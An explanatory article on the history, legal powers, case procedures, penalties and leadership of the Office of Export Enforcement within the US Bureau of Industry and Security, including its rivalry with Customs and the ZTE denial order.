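# The Office of Export Enforcement at the US Bureau of Industry and Security: origins, legal powers and place in the Commerce Department

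## How the Commerce Department came to have its own export agents

The Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) is the criminal investigation office of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce. Its special agents investigate people and companies suspected of illegally exporting American goods, software or technology. The Department of Commerce's *Washington Office of Export Enforcement* page describes the agents as sworn federal officers who can make arrests, execute search warrants, serve subpoenas, and seize goods about to leave the country illegally. The officials who decide which exports to license also work in BIS.

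The Commerce Department exists mostly to help American businesses sell things, which makes it an odd place for an armed investigative unit. Senators, the Customs Service and federal prosecutors have all argued at various times that the unit belonged elsewhere.

### Dual-use items and export licenses

A dual-use item is a good, a piece of software or a technology with both civilian and military uses. Some are obvious, such as certain electronics and chemicals, but others are less so. In U.S. Senate hearings published as *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982), a Pentagon official described arguments over a hospital CAT scanner that arose because of its embedded computer.

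An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a foreign buyer. The State Department handles weapons, and by default every weapons export needs approval. Dual-use items come under Commerce's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which let most items go to most countries without a license unless the rules specifically require one. Whether a license is required depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The EAR also cover reexports, which are shipments of American items from one foreign country to another. Otherwise, a buyer in a friendly country could send the goods on to an unfriendly one, which is the most common form of what export officials call diversion.

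These rules are hard to police because the same machine may be legal to ship to one customer and a crime to ship to another, and the crate looks the same in both cases.

The United States long restricted exports only in wartime and other emergencies. The Export Control Act of 1949 was the first comprehensive peacetime law on dual-use goods, according to *Defending the "Higher Walls"* (Bartlett and Poling, 2015). Congress meant it to be temporary but kept renewing it for twenty years. The law gave the authority to the President, and Commerce did the licensing. Commerce suited the role in some ways because export controls served partly an economic purpose, keeping scarce materials at home, and the department presumably knew better than the military what American firms made and who bought it.

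As relations with Moscow improved, Congress changed the law to favour trade. The Export Administration Act of 1969 relaxed export controls, and its 1979 successor required Commerce to consider the trade balance and the rights of exporters alongside national security. Morehead (1988) was a law professor who had earlier prosecuted export cases for the Justice Department. In *Export Controls*, Morehead argued that the State Department had the easier job because it only had to restrict weapons, while Commerce had to both promote and restrain exports.

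### The Compliance Division and the hearings of 1982

At the start of the 1980s, the Commerce officials who pursued illegal exports worked in a Compliance Division inside the office that issued export licenses. In October 1981 its director, Sharon Connelly, sent the year's enforcement figures to William Skidmore, the head of the licensing office. By April 1982 Skidmore was acting director of the division and also ran the department's antiboycott office. The export statutes did not yet give the division's investigators power to make arrests or carry guns.

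In May 1982 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held five days of hearings on the loss of American technology to the Soviet bloc. The subcommittee's Democratic staff had spent about 15 months preparing them. Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia opened by saying that the executive branch had reportedly put too little attention and too few resources into enforcement under both the current and previous administrations. According to Morehead, Nunn also argued that Commerce had been short of staff and training for law enforcement since at least 1963.

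The exhibits included the indictment of Werner Bruchhausen, Anatoli Maluta and two others, whom prosecutors accused of exporting to Soviet bloc countries. Commerce had barred three of the four from all US exports in April 1981, four months before the Los Angeles Times reported the criminal charges. The department could therefore act against a suspected smuggling ring, but it had little capacity to find one.

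The hearing record also contains an inspection of the Compliance Division by the department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog. Senator William Cohen summarized the findings at a hearing the following year. Commerce had failed to give the division adequate resources, policy guidance or management direction, which had created at least the perception of a "de facto supremacy of trade promotion" over export control. The department had also not taken the lead in coordinating other agencies' work against illegal exports. The Senate's own 1982 report was harsher. Senate staff found Commerce "not comfortable with the task of limiting the sale of anything", and the report quoted a Commerce investigator who conceded that the KGB could not have organized the department's enforcement better for Soviet purposes.

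The two complaints call for different remedies. Having too few investigators with too little direction would have crippled enforcement in any department, and Commerce could fix that without moving enforcement elsewhere. A conflict of interest between promoting exports and policing them could only be fixed by separating the two functions. The Inspector General had solid findings on the neglect, but on the conflict, Cohen's summary refers more cautiously to a perception.

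Commerce offered the first remedy. Lawrence Brady, the Assistant Secretary for Trade Administration, told the senators that the department had recently established a new export enforcement organization under a former federal prosecutor with experience of diversion cases. This was almost certainly the beginning of OEE. The best estimate of its starting date is the spring of 1982, because the Compliance Division still had an acting director that April and Brady described the new organization as already in place in May. The name "Office of Export Enforcement" was in use by July 1985, when Congress wrote it into law.

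### The contest with Customs

The new office had a much larger rival in the Customs Service, which was then part of the Treasury and policed the ports. In 1981 Customs began Operation Exodus, a program to stop illegal exports of arms and dual-use goods. Its inspectors picked out cargo to examine and checked the declarations that shippers file, while its agents investigated suspected smugglers at home and overseas. Customs staff did not always know what they were looking at, and the Pentagon official who had brought up the CAT scanner told the U.S. Senate subcommittee that the Defense Department was preparing a "Mushroom Book" to help them recognize high technology.

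Commerce needed the manpower and border powers of Customs, which in turn needed Commerce's license files and its specialists who could tell whether a machine required a license.

In February 1983 several senators proposed bills to take enforcement away from Commerce. A June 1983 Senate Banking Committee report describes them (copy in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Export Administration* folder). Senator John Heinz proposed giving Customs the main responsibility for enforcement. So did Nunn and Senator Lawton Chiles, who also wanted stronger powers for Customs agents. Senator Jake Garn and a large group of colleagues wanted to move both licensing and enforcement to a new independent agency, the Office of Strategic Trade. Theodore Thau, who had spent 26 years in export control at Commerce, testified in support of removing enforcement from the department. He told the Senate that the conflict could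 not be solved while one department both promoted trade and controlled exports, because officials who promote trade bring businessmen good news while those who control exports bring them refusals and charges.

None of these plans became law. Congress took two more years to agree, and in the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985* it kept both agencies in the field and divided the ground between them:

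- Commerce could investigate inside the United States, and could search for, detain and seize goods anywhere in the country except at the ports.
- Customs kept the ports. Commerce officers could search or seize there only if the Commissioner of Customs agreed.
- Customs would investigate abroad. Commerce could check foreign buyers before and after a licensed shipment, and could pursue boycott cases, but the Act gave it no general power to investigate overseas.
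- The two agencies had to share licensing and enforcement information on request.

The 1985 law also gave Commerce's investigators police powers. The Secretary of Commerce could designate OEE employees to execute warrants, to arrest without a warrant anyone they saw violating the Act or had probable cause to believe had violated it, and to carry firearms while doing either. The Attorney General had to approve guidelines for the use of these powers. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section describes them as authorities "first conferred" in 1985.

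Congress dealt with the conflict of interest in the same Act by creating an Under Secretary for Export Administration with two assistant secretaries. The department then moved export control from the International Trade Administration, its trade promotion arm, to a separate Bureau of Export Administration. The new bureau opened on October 1, 1987, according to the legal research site Counsel Stack, and took its present name, the Bureau of Industry and Security, in April 2002. This was less than Thau had asked for. Export promotion and export control now had separate heads, but both still reported to the Secretary of Commerce.

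### The office in 1993

The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, gave the fullest early account of how the arrangement worked (GAO 1993). It spent more than a year and a half on the subject, visited field offices of both agencies and interviewed 36 current and former federal prosecutors who knew the agencies' cases.

OEE had 66 special agents, spread between headquarters and eight field offices. Customs had about 3,000 agents in 137 domestic offices, and another 23 offices abroad, but its agents also dealt with drugs, fraud and money laundering. In fiscal 1992 they did the work of 89 full-time agents on the category of cases that mainly covered dual-use exports, so the two agencies were not far apart in the amount of work they put into the problem.

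OEE's total staff fell from 111 in fiscal 1988 to 79 in fiscal 1992, and its director planned to cut the number of agents from 66 to about 50. Customs' export enforcement effort dropped by 31 percent over the same four years. The end of the Cold War was part of the reason. The United States and its allies lifted controls on many goods in 1990, and license applications to Commerce fell from 97,902 a year in fiscal 1988 to 25,631 in fiscal 1992. OEE also lost staff because its budget stayed roughly level while overtime and locality pay for agents rose. Congress had authorized about 30 more enforcement positions than Commerce filled, but those positions never received funding.

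GAO also set out what each agency could legally do:

| Power in 1993 | Customs | Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Search without a warrant at ports and borders | Yes | No |
| Investigate abroad | Yes, if the host government agrees | Only with Customs' consent |
| Take ownership of seized property (forfeiture) | Yes | No |
| Run undercover operations | Yes, with special authorities such as setting up front companies | Yes, but without the special authorities |
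| Impose fines and export bans without a criminal trial | No | Yes |

In 1990 Congress passed a bill that would have given Commerce forfeiture authority and the special undercover authorities, but the President vetoed it for reasons unrelated to either.

Administrative penalties mattered a good deal in practice. In fiscal 1992 OEE opened 541 criminal cases, and its own investigations produced seven arrests, three indictments and four convictions. That year Commerce also imposed $3.6 million in civil fines, sent 348 warning letters and denied export privileges in 53 cases. Administrative penalties require less proof than a criminal conviction, and they can reach a foreign company that will never appear in an American court.

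Between fiscal 1988 and 1990, Customs had more than four times as many arrests, indictments and convictions as Commerce. Its combined total then fell from 92 in fiscal 1990 to 18 in fiscal 1992, while Commerce's fell from 20 to 14. Most of the prosecutors saw no real difference in the quality of the two agencies' work, and the Justice Department accepted about a third of the referrals from each. These figures don't show how much smuggling either agency stopped, which GAO said it could not measure because there are no figures for undetected illegal exports.

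### What the rivalry cost

The worst problem GAO found was that the two agencies would not work together. The 1985 division of territory had given them boundaries to dispute.

Commerce and Customs fought over foreign travel. In May 1992 Commerce asked Customs to agree to trips by Commerce agents to several countries. Customs refused and told Commerce to hand over its leads. Commerce then went directly to the US embassies, with letters of support from federal prosecutors. Customs complained to the State Department, which withdrew the agents' clearances. The two agencies did not agree to pursue the cases jointly until late that year. Commerce officials said the criminal side of the investigations would already have been finished if not for the dispute.

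Customs and Commerce also fought over what counted as a port. Customs argued that a freight forwarder's warehouse could be the "functional equivalent" of one, so Commerce needed Customs' consent to seize goods there. Commerce pointed out that Congress had wanted a narrow definition. The dispute mattered because Commerce had no forfeiture power and relied on agencies such as Customs to take over what it seized. The formal seizure of one shipment took more than seven months. In another case, Customs was still refusing to help two years after Commerce had detained the goods.

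The longest-running dispute was about Commerce's licensing database. Customs had wanted full access since the early 1980s so that inspectors could quickly tell whether a shipment was legal. Commerce worried about the cost, the load on its computers and the confidentiality of exporters' information.

GAO thought the law was fairly clear on two of these points and agreed with Customs on both. Commerce needed consent to investigate abroad, and it could legally share the database if Customs protected the data. But the agencies had no reason to cooperate. Their success was measured by arrests and convictions, so they competed for them. They also counted the results of joint cases differently. Over five years, Customs reported 51 arrests, indictments and convictions from these cases, while Commerce reported 89. After eight years of failed attempts, the agencies signed two agreements in September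 1993, one on licensing data and one on investigations.

### Where to put the agents

GAO compared five ways to organize the work and favored two. One was to keep both agencies and make them cooperate, building on the new agreements. The objection to this was their poor record of cooperating. The other, more drastic option was to give Customs all the criminal investigations. Most of the prosecutors preferred this because it would end the duplication and put the cases with the agency that had border powers and offices abroad.

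The argument against the move was that Commerce's agents worked alongside the licensing staff and could warn them that a buyer looked unreliable before the goods left the country. They also worked only on exports, while Customs could move its agents to drug cases. This is the best argument for having export agents at Commerce, but enforcement and licensing staff worked together less closely than it suggested. OEE staff reviewed 14 percent of license applications in fiscal 1992, and licensing officials approved about a tenth of the applications that enforcement staff had wanted to deny. GAO asked about 54 of these approvals. Enforcement staff had changed their minds in 38 cases, but Commerce could find no record that anyone had consulted them about the other 16. In 1993 the department programmed its computers to block a license until the two sides had resolved their disagreement.

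The remaining options had less support. Commerce was too small to take over all the investigations. Giving it the same powers as Customs would probably have made the turf war worse, and most of the prosecutors opposed it. A new agency would have avoided Commerce's conflict of interest and Customs' competing priorities, but it would have been expensive to set up, and several prosecutors thought it would be too small to be effective. Commerce favored keeping the shared system and improving cooperation. Customs endorsed none of the five options. The agents stayed in Commerce, although the Obama administration later revived the idea of moving them, this time to the Department of Homeland Security.

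### Powers that expired

Everything Congress gave OEE in 1985 was part of the Export Administration Act, a temporary law that Congress did not always renew on time. Bartlett and Poling describe gaps lasting from a few days to many years. The Act expired again on August 20, 2001, and Congress never revived it.

Whenever the Export Administration Act lapsed, the President would declare a national emergency and keep the EAR in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate trade in response to a foreign threat. Exporters still needed licenses and faced penalties under IEEPA for breaking the rules. But the agents' authority to make arrests and carry firearms came from the Export Administration Act alone, so the emergency orders did not extend it.

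During a lapse in this authority, the US Marshals Service, a federal law enforcement agency in the Justice Department, swore in OEE's agents as special deputies so that they would have basic police powers. After August 2001, the agents depended on this stopgap for almost nine years.

Congress ended the arrangement with section 305 of the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010 (CISADA), which allowed OEE agents to use their police powers to enforce the EAR even when the Export Administration Act had lapsed and only IEEPA kept the rules in force. The agents no longer needed the Marshals, but they had no permanent export statute behind them until the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

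## What the agents may do and how a case proceeds

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) became law on August 13, 2018, as part of that year's defense authorization act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), it has no expiration date, so the agents' police powers can no longer lapse. Section 1761 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4820) gives those powers to the Secretary of Commerce, who delegates them.

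### The powers in section 1761

**Records and subpoenas.** Commerce can inspect the books and records of anyone subject to the Act, and can subpoena people to testify under oath or produce documents. It cannot punish a refusal itself, but it can go to a federal district court, which may order the person to comply after a hearing and may punish disobedience as contempt. Witnesses cannot refuse to answer on the ground that the answers would incriminate them. But an individual who claims the privilege against self-incrimination receives immunity, so prosecutors cannot use the compelled testimony, or evidence derived from it, against that person. Agents therefore have good reason not to compel testimony from someone they hope to see prosecuted.

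In 1993 Commerce needed the Customs Service's consent to investigate overseas. ECRA drops that condition and allows investigations outside the United States "consistent with applicable law". But an American statute cannot give agents police powers on foreign soil, so they still need the host government's permission.

**Search, detention and seizure.** Agents can search for, detain and seize controlled items "in any form", which includes software and technical data as well as physical goods. They can also search vehicles, ships and aircraft that they believe are carrying illegal exports. The 1985 law had kept Commerce out of the ports unless Customs agreed, but section 1761 has no such restriction. The Fourth Amendment still applies, so agents usually need a warrant. Customs officers can search cargo at the border without one under their own statutes. Section 1761 does not clearly give Commerce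 agents the same power, so OEE still has a practical reason to call on Customs officers at a port.

Commerce's seizures can now lead directly to forfeiture, whereas in 1993 Commerce had to persuade another agency to take over whatever it had seized. In a civil forfeiture, the government proceeds against the property itself and does not have to convict anyone. The owner can contest the forfeiture in court.

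ECRA keeps the powers to carry firearms, execute warrants and make arrests that Congress first gave OEE's agents in 1985, but drops the earlier requirement for guidelines approved by the Attorney General.

Commerce can inspect a foreign buyer before granting a license and verify after shipment that the goods are where they should be. It also had this power in 1985. The checks depend on cooperation from the buyer and the host government.

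**Undercover businesses.** Undercover agents could always pose as buyers, but running a convincing front company is harder because ordinary federal law restricts how agencies lease property, set up corporations, bank money and spend what they earn. ECRA lifts many of these restrictions for export investigations, so OEE can set up a trading company, run it commercially and use the proceeds to cover the operation's costs. Money the operation no longer needs goes to the Treasury, and Commerce must tell the head of the Government Accountability Office before disposing of a front company worth more than $50,000. Customs already had such powers in 1993.

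ECRA also amended the federal wiretap law, 18 U.S.C. 2516, which lists the crimes that can justify intercepting private communications. The Congressional Research Service counts wiretaps among the new powers. Before agents can start a wiretap, a senior Justice Department official must approve the application, and a judge must find probable cause and conclude that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous.

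Section 1761 also requires agencies with enforcement powers to exchange the licensing and enforcement information they need, which was the subject of the long dispute over Commerce's database. The section does not change the Department of Homeland Security's own authorities. Congress thus removed most of the legal handicaps Commerce had in 1993, but did not make OEE the only agency enforcing export controls.

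### From a lead to a case

Some cases begin when analysts compare the electronic declarations that exporters file for many shipments with license records and with what they know about the buyer. A small trading company that suddenly orders far more equipment than it could use is an obvious lead. Other cases begin with information from employees, competitors, freight forwarders, banks, intelligence agencies or foreign governments, or with companies reporting themselves. A case may also begin when an inspector visits a buyer's address and finds no sign of the goods.

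The agent must then establish what the item was, where it went, who received it and whether the shipment needed a license. Deciding whether it needed a license often requires technical judgment, so the agent asks the bureau's licensing staff for a formal determination.

Purchase orders, invoices, bank transfers and shipping records show the route of the goods. Emails and chat messages are often better evidence of what the participants knew. Agents collect this material through interviews, subpoenas and search warrants, and sometimes through undercover purchases. If the goods have not left the country, agents may detain them while they investigate.

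Many inquiries end with no action or a warning letter. In the more serious ones, the main question is whether the evidence shows a deliberate crime or only a breach of the rules. The government can pursue criminal and administrative cases over the same conduct, and often does against large companies.

### The criminal path

OEE's agents can make arrests, but they do not decide whom to prosecute. They take the evidence to a US Attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for a district. The Justice Department's National Security Division in Washington also reviews export charges.

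Prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant acted willfully, which in practice means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Courts generally do not require proof that the defendant knew which regulation applied. An engineer who misreads a technical threshold and ships a controlled machine has probably not committed a crime. Prosecutors have much better evidence of willfulness if a broker invents a customer in Malaysia to hide that the real one is in China.

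The criminal offenses in section 1760 of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4819) include attempting or conspiring to break the export rules and helping someone else break them. They also include buying, storing, financing or forwarding an item knowing that it is part of a violation, so people other than the shipper can be prosecuted. Lying to investigators or on an export document is a separate offense.

Prosecutors may use a grand jury, which can demand documents and testimony and decides whether to indict. Grand jury secrecy rules limit what prosecutors can pass to Commerce's lawyers for an administrative case, so agents working on both the criminal and administrative cases have to keep track of how they obtained each piece of evidence.

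### The administrative path

BIS lawyers handle the administrative cases and generally do not have to prove intent. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington held that Commerce could impose civil penalties under the earlier export law even if the exporter did not know it was breaking the rules. Some charges, such as acting with intent to evade the regulations, still require proof of a state of mind.

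BIS usually begins by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which opens negotiations. If negotiations fail, the bureau files a formal charging letter and the company has 30 days to answer. An administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside the executive branch, then takes evidence and decides whether the bureau has shown that a violation more likely than not occurred. ECRA lets Commerce appoint its own judges or borrow them from other agencies. The judge's decision in an export case is a recommendation, which the Under Secretary who runs BIS can affirm, change or set aside.

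Few companies go that far. ECRA preserves the government's power to settle, and a typical settlement combines a fine with promises to audit exports and improve compliance. The bureau may suspend an export ban or part of the fine on condition that the company stays in compliance. A settlement spares the company a public hearing and lets the bureau monitor it for several years.

A company that finds a violation can make a voluntary self-disclosure to OEE. It sends an initial notice and then normally has 180 days to provide a full account. The disclosure earns credit only if the notice arrives before the government learns substantially the same facts from another source. Most disclosures end in a warning letter or no action. In September 2024, BIS began treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

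Disclosure carries some risk, because the company gives investigators evidence they might never have found. The Justice Department has a separate disclosure policy for possible crimes, and telling only Commerce does not satisfy it. But a company that discovers a serious violation must also consider the chance that a bank, a former employee or a customer will report it first.

Liability does not depend on intent, so exporters need to understand the rules. ECRA calls for the government to treat an effective compliance program as a mitigating factor. Penalties were rising in 2026 while government training and outreach had slowed, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. This is a problem for smaller exporters, who are more likely to make honest mistakes.

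### The maximum penalties

A criminal conviction under ECRA carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The court also orders forfeiture of the proceeds of the crime and any property used to commit it. A general federal sentencing law allows a larger fine in some cases, up to twice the gain or loss from the offense.

The maximum civil penalty is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $374,474 by 2025. The eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* still listed that figure in August 2026. The White House budget director, Vought (2026), explained to agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* that the sum did not rise that year because a government shutdown had prevented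 the collection of the necessary price data.

The maximum civil fine for a violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the fixed sum applies only to transactions worth less than $187,237. If a company ships $10 million worth of servers to a buyer in China without the license it needed, the maximum fine is $20 million. If it ships a single $50,000 server, twice the value is only $100,000, so the maximum is $374,474.

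The ceiling applies to each violation, and one shipment can involve several. If the company also lied on the export declaration, the bureau could charge that separately, and the combined maximum would rise to $40 million. Splitting the order into ten $1 million shipments would not lower the original $20 million maximum, because each shipment would have its own $2 million ceiling.

Actual fines are often much lower. Under the penalty guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, the starting point depends on whether the violation was "egregious" and whether the company disclosed it. For the single charge of shipping $10 million of servers without a license, the guidelines give these starting points:

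| Type of case | Company disclosed it | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

The bureau then adjusts the amount for factors such as cooperation, past violations and harm to national security. Disclosure halves the maximum starting point in either kind of case, which creates a strong incentive to disclose when the transaction is large.

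Several members of Congress think the maximum is too low. A House bill would raise the fixed sum to $1.2 million and the multiple from two to four (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*, 2025), which would make the maximum for the server shipment $40 million. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44–0 in April 2026 (Congress Docket, *H.R. 5853*, 2025), and Senators Kennedy and Kim introduced a Senate bill for the same purpose.

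Another proposal would give the government more time to bring export cases. The limit is normally five years, which is not long when the evidence lies with foreign companies and the goods have passed through several countries. A bill described in *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie, would extend it to ten years for both civil and criminal cases. Congress had already made that change for sanctions cases under IEEPA in 2024. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by the same 44–0 vote, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), and Mackenzie later offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

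Neither change appears to have become law by early December 2026. Congress amended ECRA in August 2025, but *Export Control Transparency Act Signed into Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes new reports to Congress on licensing rather than new penalties or police powers. Congressional leaders had also agreed to attach three export control bills to the next defense act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the bills as dealing with chip sales, chip tracking and chipmaking equipment.

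### Denial orders and the ZTE case

A company that depends on American technology may fear a denial order more than a fine. The order bars the company from taking part in exports of items subject to the EAR and bars others from supplying it with those items.

BIS can impose a denial order as the penalty in an administrative case. It can also deny export privileges for up to ten years after a criminal conviction, and since 2020 the director of OEE has signed these orders. Convictions for smuggling, espionage, conspiracy and lying to federal officials can qualify, as can convictions for export offenses under ECRA. The bureau can extend the ban to related companies and people, which makes it harder for a convicted exporter to keep exporting under a relative's name.

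ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, showed how much damage a denial order can do. The case predates ECRA and rested on the older emergency powers. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty and accept about $1.19 billion in combined criminal and civil penalties for illegally sending American equipment to Iran and obstructing the investigation. It had also made shipments to North Korea. Commerce imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it, so ZTE could keep buying American parts as long as it complied with the settlement.

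ZTE had told the government that it would discipline the employees involved. Commerce later found that the company had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses and had made false statements about it. On April 15, 2018, the department activated the suspended denial order. Because the order was already part of the settlement, the department did not have to prove a new smuggling case before a judge. ZTE relied on American chips and software, and within a month it announced that its main business operations had stopped.

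President Trump then intervened on ZTE's behalf. In June 2018 the company agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior management, and accept compliance monitors chosen by Commerce for ten years. The department lifted the ban in July and replaced it with a new ten-year suspended order. The threat of a denial order had given Commerce considerable leverage. But the decision to end the ban came after talks between the American and Chinese presidents, so the White House could trade away the bureau's strongest penalty.

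### Acting before a hearing

An ordinary denial order comes at the end of a case, when the goods may already have been shipped. BIS can act sooner with a temporary denial order. The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement signs it and does not have to notify the company first. The bureau must show that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation. A violation counts as imminent if it is about to happen or very likely.

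A temporary denial order lasts up to 180 days. The Assistant Secretary can renew it any number of times, for another 180 days each time or for up to a year if the bureau shows a pattern of repeated or continuing violations. Commerce issued one against the Iranian airline Mahan Airways in 2008 and was still renewing it sixteen years later.

The objection is that a company can lose its suppliers and customers before anyone has heard its side. It can appeal to an administrative law judge at any time and can oppose a renewal, but the first order may already have ruined it. The official who signs the order also supervises the investigators who ask for it, and the Under Secretary, who heads the bureau, makes the final decision on an appeal.

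The government's main answer is that exports are hard to reverse. If agents had to warn a smuggler and wait for a hearing, the smuggler could ship the goods in the meantime, and no later fine would bring them back. For much the same reason, American courts have long accepted that the government may sometimes seize property before holding a hearing. This argument is convincing for a first order against a company with a shipment ready to leave, but less so for a tenth renewal, when the bureau has had years to bring an ordinary case. Still, the bureau has few alternatives when a foreign company keeps breaking the rules and never appears in court.

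ECRA also exempts most export control work from the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption, in 50 U.S.C. 4821, removes the usual requirement for public comment on new rules and the usual route for challenging agency decisions in court. It keeps the right to a formal hearing before the bureau imposes a civil penalty. ECRA shields investigative files from public release, though congressional committees can ask for them.

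The case for the exemption is that export controls are part of foreign policy and defense, where the government may need to act quickly and rely on secret information. Advance notice of a new restriction could also prompt companies to rush shipments out before it took effect. In November 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* imposed new chip controls on the day of publication and gave the public 60 days to comment afterward. ECRA requires the President to notify two congressional committees before changing the EAR, but affected companies have no comparable right.

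Companies can still bring some challenges in court. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List, the bureau's list of foreign parties that face special license requirements. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company could not bring its challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act. The company could argue that Commerce had plainly exceeded its legal powers, but the court found that this argument was unlikely to succeed. Companies can also bring constitutional claims.

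An exporter facing a fine from Commerce could also make a newer constitutional argument, based on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud had a right to a jury trial when the government sought civil penalties, so the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges. But the Court still allowed agencies to decide some matters without a jury, and its examples included immigration and customs duties, which are closer to export control than securities fraud is.

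## Who directs the office and whom it works with

Department orders delegate nearly all of the Secretary of Commerce's enforcement powers under ECRA to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS. The Under Secretary oversees both licensing and enforcement through two assistant secretaries. The Assistant Secretary for Export Administration runs licensing, and the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement supervises OEE's director.

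### What each official decides

OEE's director supervises the agents and their cases, can open an administrative case by issuing a charging letter, and signs the denial orders that follow criminal convictions. Appeals against those orders do not go through the Assistant Secretary. One of the orders in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges* (2025) gave a convicted exporter 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary.

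The Assistant Secretary approves most settlements and rules on OEE's requests for temporary denial orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges*, for example, extended a ban on the Russian carrier Ural Airlines at OEE's request.

The Assistant Secretary also sets enforcement policy, often by memo. In June 2022 Matthew Axelrod, who held the post under President Biden, stopped letting companies settle without admitting what they had done. The change required no new law, and a successor could reverse it just as easily.

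The Assistant Secretary does not control some important decisions. Licensing officials rule on licenses, and the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute. OEE can propose adding a company to the Entity List, but the decision belongs to the End-User Review Committee, which includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments and sometimes the Treasury.

### Who holds the posts

Howard Lutnick was still Secretary of Commerce in November 2026, when Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to demand tougher enforcement, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS leadership and offices* lists Jeffrey Kessler as Under Secretary and David Peters as Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement. The Senate Banking Committee approved Peters 13 to 11, along party lines, in July 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren called him "woefully unprepared",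 according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement* (2025).

It is less clear who runs OEE. John Sonderman, its director for several years, was filling in as Assistant Secretary by March 2025 and later became Peters's principal deputy. Dan Clutch served as acting director, then left for the machinery maker Caterpillar in August 2025 (Freifeld and Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say*). Kevin Kurland, who had spent 28 years at BIS and had been principal deputy before Sonderman, left in December 2025.

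Steven Fisher was signing orders as OEE's acting director by then. BIS advertised the permanent job in February 2026 at a salary of up to $228,000, according to FreshGovJobs' *Director Office of Export Enforcement* (2026). The bureau was looking for a deputy director in May. In October, BIS's *Enforcement leadership* page named Peters and Sonderman but no OEE director, so the outcome of the search for a director is uncertain.

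### Analysts, agents and boycott specialists

Besides OEE, Peters supervises the Office of Enforcement Analysis (OEA), which studies buyers and shipments, and the Office of Antiboycott Compliance (OAC), which enforces the ban on joining certain foreign boycotts. The offices share information with one another.

Suppose an American manufacturer applies for a license to sell vibration-testing equipment, which can be used in missile development, to a trading company in Kuwait. OEA's analysts look for the buyer in shipping records, old license applications and intelligence reports. They find almost nothing, so they ask an export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, to visit the buyer's address. The officer finds an apartment with no sign of a business. OEA reports this to the licensing staff, who can refuse the license.

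The analysts then search export declarations for the same address and find that a company in Illinois has already shipped similar equipment there without a license. OEA refers the possible violation to OEE. Agents in Chicago ask the licensing staff whether the shipment needed a license and subpoena the company's records. The records include a purchase order with a request that the company certify that none of the goods came from Israel. The agents send a copy to OAC, because signing that certificate could break the law even if the export was legal.

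BIS completed more than 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, according to its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). Officers stationed abroad cannot reach every country. OEE agents also fly from the United States to visit buyers under the Sentinel program, according to the bureau's *Office of Export Enforcement (OEE)* page.

### The antiboycott law

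In the 1970s, Arab League countries boycotted Israel and pressured foreign companies to do the same. They asked American exporters to certify that they had no dealings with Israel and blacklisted companies that did. Congress did not want American companies helping to enforce a boycott of a friendly country, so in 1977 it amended the export control law to prohibit such help.

Commerce already administered that law, so it took on the boycott work too. In April 1982, William Skidmore was in charge of both kinds of enforcement.

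The present law is the Anti-Boycott Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4841 to 4843). Part 760 of the EAR contains the detailed rules. They cover American companies and the foreign subsidiaries they control, and they apply to any foreign boycott of a friendly country that the United States does not support. A company may not, in support of such a boycott:

- refuse to do business with the boycotted country or with a blacklisted company;
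- discriminate against an American because of race, religion, sex or national origin;
- tell the boycotting country about its business relationships with the boycotted country or with blacklisted companies.

The distinctions can be small. For example, an exporter can usually certify that its goods came from the United States, but not that they did not come from Israel.

Unlike most civil export charges, the boycott charges listed above require proof of intent to comply with or support the boycott. Companies must also report many of the boycott requests they receive, and OAC can penalize a company for failing to report a request even if it refused the request.

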